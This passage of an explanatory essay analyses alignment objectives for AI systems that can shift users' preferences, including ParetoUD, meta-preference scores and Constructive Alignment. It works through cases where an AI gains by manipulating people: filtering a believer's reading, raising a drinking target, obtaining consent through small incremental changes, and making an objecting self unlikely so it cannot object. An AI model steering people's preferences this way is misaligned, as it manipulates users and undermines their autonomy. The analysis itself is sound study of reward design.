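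A high rating from one self also cannot outweigh another self's objection. Natural Bob rates ten steps of constant exposure to conspiracy theories at −1,000 and ten steps of inaction at 100, so exposure fails the test even if influenced Bob rates each step of it at a million. Each self compares only its own totals, so designers don't need to put different selves' ratings on a common scale. In the example where the person prefers inaction in both preference states but gives higher ratings once influenced, the AI leaves them alone.

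### Results in the five examples

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for both methods in five small examples. They also add their own verdicts, which they call moral judgments that readers may reject.

| Example | Natural-shifts score | Their verdict | ParetoUD | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Does nothing | Good | Does nothing | Good |
| Derek and poetry | Encourages him | Bad | Does nothing | Good |
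| Clickbait | Shows clickbait | Bad | Shows news | Good |
| Diana on the couch | Does nothing | Roughly acceptable | Does nothing | Roughly acceptable |
| Charlie's drinking target | Raises it to 3 | Hard to assess | Raises it to 3 | Hard to assess |

In all five examples, the person would keep their starting preferences if left alone, so the natural-shifts score is identical to the initial-reward score and leads to the same policies. The examples therefore can't show the advantage of the natural-shifts score for people whose preferences change on their own, as Alice's do.

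ParetoUD protects Derek because unhappy Derek would rather not be a poet. It also rules out clickbait, because the disillusioned user prefers news.

But it still raises Charlie's drinking target, which leaves him anxious. The Charlie who aims for three units is just as anxious when he rates a life without the AI's persuasion. If he loses one point for each missing unit, he rates drinking two units at −5 and drinking one at −6, so he accepts the policy that made him anxious. ParetoUD never compares him with the calm Charlie who would otherwise have existed.

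The same gap permits much worse outcomes. Suppose an AI can either do nothing or take an action that is worth a tiny amount ε to the starting self but leaves the person so depressed that they rate every possible step at −K. The depressed self gives both policies the same total, −KH, so they don't object to the action and it passes the test. Inaction is not Pareto-efficient, because the action gains the starting self ε and no other self loses. ParetoUD therefore requires the action, however large K is.

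ParetoUD therefore gives later selves a say in what the AI does, but it doesn't protect the person from acquiring preferences that make every outcome look bad. The starting self can block such a change only by giving a low rating to the action that causes it or to its effects on the world.

### What the veto costs

ParetoUD lets an AI change someone if every possible self accepts the result. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to do either. Undecided Taylor rates the two careers equally, while the cook and the teacher each prefer their own. All three agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD lets the AI persuade Taylor to take up either career.

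The rule gives the AI no reason to pick one career over the other. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, might share the gains fairly among the selves. If designers broke the tie with the real-time score, the AI would favour whichever career made Taylor easier to please, though it still couldn't leave any self worse off than if it did nothing.

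Such agreement may be uncommon. In four of the five examples, only inaction passes, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow helpful influence, yet the personal trainer in their example is never allowed to nudge Diana, because her tired self objects. They suggest that when no helpful policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

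A person's past selves can also veto help. Suppose that refusing fast food counts as inaction and that Alice becomes relaxed about it on her own after week five. Health-minded Alice is still on the panel and rates all ten weeks. Each order lowers her total by 10 points, so the assistant may not order a pizza even in week seven. Relaxed Alice ends up as frustrated as under the initial-reward score. ParetoUD fails in this case, which the natural-shifts score handles well, but it handles Derek's case well, where the natural-shifts score fails.

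An assistant with more options might avoid some vetoes, because each self judges a policy by its total score. Suppose the assistant can add a walk to a fast-food order, and the walk raises health-minded Alice's score by 12 points and lowers relaxed Alice's by 3. Compared with a refusal, the combination leaves health-minded Alice 2 points better off and relaxed Alice 12, so neither vetoes it.

Designers could also replace the veto with a softer rule, such as minimax regret. This rule measures how far each self falls short of its own best policy and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Carroll and colleagues expect it to favour manipulation in some cases, because it compares the sizes of different selves' ratings. Bob's ratings are one such case. Each step with exposure to conspiracy theories adds 110 points to natural Bob's shortfall, and each step without it adds 200 to influenced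 Bob's. The largest shortfall is smallest, at 770 points, when the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories in seven of ten steps.

### Choosing the panel

A preference state counts as reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring, even if the AI would never follow that policy. Suppose an AI tutor could teach a woman statistics, but could also use months of propaganda to make her despise education. The tutor doesn't plan to do this, but the self it could produce would rate the lessons below inaction and veto them. A more persuasive tutor could produce more such selves, so it may be able to help less under ParetoUD.

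Designers could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would then have to decide which ways of changing someone are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid that decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preventing undesirable shifts requires distinguishing legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. It also argues that when someone's values change, and not just their knowledge, the new preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. Giving every self the same information therefore wouldn't settle which selves should do the scoring.

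Excluding unlikely selves is not necessarily neutral, because how likely a self is depends on what the AI does. If designers measured likelihood under the AI's own policy, the AI could exclude a self who would score it badly by making that self unlikely to appear.

Some people might want to add a wiser version of themselves, even one they could never become. Carroll and colleagues note that adding an unreachable self makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy. The wiser self could veto a policy but couldn't overrule another self's veto.

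Designers would have to learn much of the panel's preferences from other people. Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure that groups people by cognitive state and learns a reward function for each group. It assumes that people in the same state give the same ratings and would change in the same ways. Errors become more serious as the panel grows, because one mistaken rating can block a policy. If 20 selves would all benefit, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly appearing to object, the chance of at least one false veto is 64%.

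### Choosing what counts as inaction

The inaction policy determines which self judges the AI under the natural-shifts score, and what each self compares the AI with under ParetoUD. When refusing fast food counted as inaction, health-minded Alice could veto every order. If the assistant instead places any order Alice types by default, relaxed Alice rates each refusal 15 points below that default, so she can veto health-minded Alice's request for refusals. The ratings are the same in both cases, and the designer's choice of default determines which Alice's preference is followed.

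The clickbait result also depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on users' upvotes to show news by default. On a site that already shows clickbait, a designer might treat showing clickbait as inaction instead. With the earlier ratings, the starting user would then veto news because it scores one point less per item than clickbait, and the site would keep showing clickbait.

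## Letting the starting self judge changes in its preferences

In the scores so far, each self rates events in the world and the AI's actions, but not changes in its own preferences. That is why ParetoUD could require an action that left someone depressed.

People do care about who they become, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one preference state to another. They don't develop the idea, but one way to write it is

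U_ext = Σ [R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_θ₀(θₜ, aₜ, θₜ₊₁)].

The new term, M_θ₀, is the starting self's rating of a change in preferences from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ when the AI takes action aₜ. Two histories with the same states and actions but different later preferences can now get different scores. The indifference ends simply because the designer has made those preferences an input to the score.

Even a weak preference of this kind can change which approach scores higher. Over ten weeks, curt refusals earned Alice's assistant 0.1 points more than explanations would have, but they left her resentful. If health-minded Alice rates becoming resentful at −1, explanations score 0.9 points higher.

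### A wish to stay devout

In an invented example, Ruth is devout and wants to remain so. She gives 10 points to each year that she ends with her faith intact. If her assistant recommends books and people freely, she has a 10% chance each year of losing her faith for good. If it filters out whatever might raise doubts, the chance is 1%, but she takes off 2 points a year because her reading is duller. Her faith doesn't affect anything else she scores.

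| What the assistant does for ten years | Expected years ended devout | Initial-reward score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends freely | 5.9 | 0 | 58.6 |
| Filters | 9.5 | −20 | 74.7 |

The initial-reward score gives the assistant no reason to filter. The extended score gives it an instrumental control incentive on her faith and is higher if it filters. Reward lock-in was a by-product in the therapy client's case, but here the AI gains from it.

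The incentive to filter is strongest for the people most likely to change their minds. If Ruth had only a 2% yearly chance of losing her faith, filtering would save about half a devout year, which adds 5 points, but it would also subtract 20, so the assistant wouldn't do it. The assistant would therefore filter the reading of a believer who was starting to question her beliefs, but not of one with few doubts.

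### Wanting to want something

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as enjoying a film while wishing one didn't. They argue that frozen user models, path-specific objectives and penalties for leaving the natural path all overlook meta-preferences. Some users welcome the way a recommender changes their tastes, and causal analysis alone cannot distinguish them from users who don't.

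Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on so much cooking. A system that preserved his dislike would fail him. They count trapping people in preferences they want to lose as a harm, along with changing people's preferences against their wishes. They also note that people with a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to be rid of it.

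The extended score can represent his wish to like mushrooms, but it may also exaggerate that wish. Suppose he would come to like mushrooms after ten weekly mushroom dinners. He rates each dinner at −3 and each later week in which he likes mushrooms at +1. The total is −20 over twenty weeks but +12 over a year, so an AI that plans a year ahead will serve the dinners. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A score that adds up ratings over time can let this happen if the horizon is long enough.

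### Rating the result or the process

Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what a person's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which concern how those preferences form. Ruth might accept losing her faith through her own reading but not through an assistant's flattery. Someone else might welcome a love of exercise but object to acquiring it from subliminal messages.

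Alice may not mind a reassuring message in itself, but may mind having her priorities changed by it. Unlike the original function, the extended one can represent this objection.

A designer also has to decide whether these attitudes add points to the score or limit which policies the AI may choose. This decision affects whether the AI gains by steering people.

| | Attitude to the result | Attitude to the process |
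|---|---|---|
| Points in the score | The AI gains by producing or preserving the preferred state | The AI gains by causing more changes of the approved kind |
| Limit on policies | The AI gains nothing by going further than the limit requires, but may have to steer to meet it | The AI gains nothing from the change itself, but may use permitted methods for other gains |

Giving points for a good process can reward an assistant for causing needless changes of mind. If Ruth gives 5 points to every change of mind that comes from open argument, her assistant earns 10 points by arguing her out of a view one month and back into it the next.

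A limit on results can also require steering. Suppose the rule is that Ruth must have at least a 90% chance of still being devout after ten years. Unfiltered recommendations break this rule because they leave her only a 35% chance, while filtering just meets it. A limit that covers only changes the assistant causes would let her lose her faith in her own way.

Limits on how the AI may influence people give it the least reason to steer their preferences. If the rule forbids deception and selective filtering, the AI earns nothing just for changing Ruth's preferences. But the rest of its score may still reward changing them by permitted means. For example, an AI scored by Charlie's original drinking target would still gain by raising that target, even if it could use only accurate health advice. Such limits also give the AI no reason to satisfy wants people acquire later.

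A ban on certain actions is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI should follow a change in a user's moral preferences depends on the reason for the change. But even repeated records of one person's choices often don't reveal that reason. A designer can check the assistant's messages for deception without knowing which of them changed Ruth's mind.

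Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent. A recommender that could predict how an item would change a user would ask before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. But after six months, the person giving consent is slightly different from the person who started, so a system could obtain consent to a long series of small changes and arrive at a result the starting self would have refused. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might also target the user's meta-preferences, which would make later changes look legitimate.

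If only the starting self's meta-preferences count, an AI gains nothing directly by changing the person's meta-preferences later, but the starting ones too can go out of date. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that wish.

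### Meta-preferences as limits in *Constructive Alignment*

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits. Their AI maximises an estimate of a person's true well-being over a whole course of events, but may choose only policies that meet certain conditions. They set out five:

| Condition | What it requires | What designers still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between layers of preference, such as urges and values, stays within a tolerance | The layers and a measure of conflict |
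| Reflective endorsement | The final self's dissatisfaction with the course of events stays within a tolerance | A way to find out how dissatisfied that self would be |
| Bounded influence | Distance from a baseline stays within a total budget and a cap at each step | The baseline, the distance measure and both limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences does not increase | A standard of evidence and a measure of error |
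| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | A formula for the condition |

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave these choices open as research questions. They also note that an AI cannot observe preferences or beliefs directly and would have to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how well the conditions would work together.

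If we count Ruth being devout as 1 and not being devout as 0, filtering moves her expected state away from the free-recommendation baseline by a total of 3.6 over ten years, so a budget of 1 would forbid it. But the condition compares only average preference states. An assistant with an even chance of making a moderate believer a zealot or an atheist might leave the average unchanged and so satisfy the condition.

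Epistemic integrity might not prevent the filtering, because keeping facts from Ruth doesn't add to her errors. The condition also covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement.

Inner coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences should change. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support their family, but whose long hours undermine that commitment. They suggest revising the work goal. But some of the measures they propose treat both sides alike, so the measured conflict would fall just as much if the person stopped caring about their family. An AI could similarly resolve the conflict between a pleasure and the guilt it causes by removing the guilt.

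The starting self also has less authority here than in the extended score, because the final self judges whether the course of events was acceptable and designers choose the limits. Kanwal and Tran call their five conditions one possible set, based on normative choices. They add that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's path already reflects addiction, discrimination or violence.

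### Lives the starting self cannot imagine

To rate a change, the starting self needs some idea of what the later life would be like. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they cannot explain to a human what it is like. Paul argues that you cannot compare the two lives by what they would be like to live, because you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one. Your friends' enthusiasm is doubtful evidence, since they now have vampires' preferences.

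Paul thinks many real decisions have this structure, including having a first child and, for someone who has always been deaf, getting a cochlear implant. A passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book calls the problem "doubly serious" because you don't know what the experience will be like, and so you don't know how it will change your preferences either.

In the extended score, M_θ₀ may therefore have no meaningful value for some later states. A reward-learning method will still produce a number for those states if queried, and the AI will act on it.

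Other philosophers think we can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's argument that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about parenthood. Kind holds that imagining an unfamiliar life is a matter of degree and that some people do it better than others. These replies are less convincing for gaining a new sense than for parenthood.

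Statistics, which an AI could collect from many people, might help too, but Moss points out that they are informative only if you know which group you belong to. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural cannot assume she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

Paul's own answer is to choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become. A starting self could rate that wish without imagining the result. It can also reject deception without knowing where it would lead. The objection is therefore more serious for ratings of results than for limits on how preferences are changed.

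### Meta-preferences with a history

Ruth's wish to stay devout may come from a community that taught her to fear doubt. The extended score would then reward the assistant for continuing that community's influence on her. Asking what she would want with full information and time to reflect may not settle the matter because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences appear in their more emotional moments instead.

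A further preference about which meta-preferences to trust would raise the same question. Carroll and colleagues mention a reply from George's 2001 economic theory of changing tastes. According to the theory, most changes affect ordinary preferences, and we can still judge those changes as long as our higher-order preferences don't change too. This helps with tastes in food but less with Ruth's case, since someone who loses her faith will probably also lose the wish to keep it.

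The starting self may also not care about its later selves at all, in which case M_θ₀ is zero everywhere and the extended score reduces to the initial-reward score. Ambitious Derek wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, so asking him to rate his future misery might change nothing. The extension lets a person protect their later selves but doesn't require them to. It leaves open whether they have the authority to refuse that protection, a question that advance directives also raise.

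### Two cases with the same structure

Carroll and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on ratings. Diana's ratings of the AI trainer match Bob's ratings of the conspiracy theories, so any rule based on ratings alone must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would nudge Diana but not Bob.

The argument depends on that judgment about Diana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic, because she may have every right not to be bothered. Someone who thinks the starting self should always decide would leave them both alone and see no conflict.

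One could also reply that the model leaves out something relevant, which better questions would reveal. Tired Diana might want to become energetic, while natural Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. The extended score can account for this difference. With the example's ratings, nudging Diana would score higher than leaving her alone only if she valued being energised at more than 110 points per step.

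Carroll and colleagues answer that designers can't expect to elicit everything relevant, and may well learn the same numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. This can happen even with meta-preferences, since tired Diana may insist that she has no wish to become someone who exercises, and rate that change exactly as Bob rates his. The two cases would then match again, and treating them differently would require a reason from outside the ratings.

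One such reason is that the AI would change Bob by giving him false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise doesn't have to mislead Diana. The epistemic-integrity condition would rule out Bob's conversion and permit the nudge, though it wouldn't show that nudging her is right. The condition is less helpful when a social media feed influences someone's hobbies or taste in travel, because there may be no factual error to measure.
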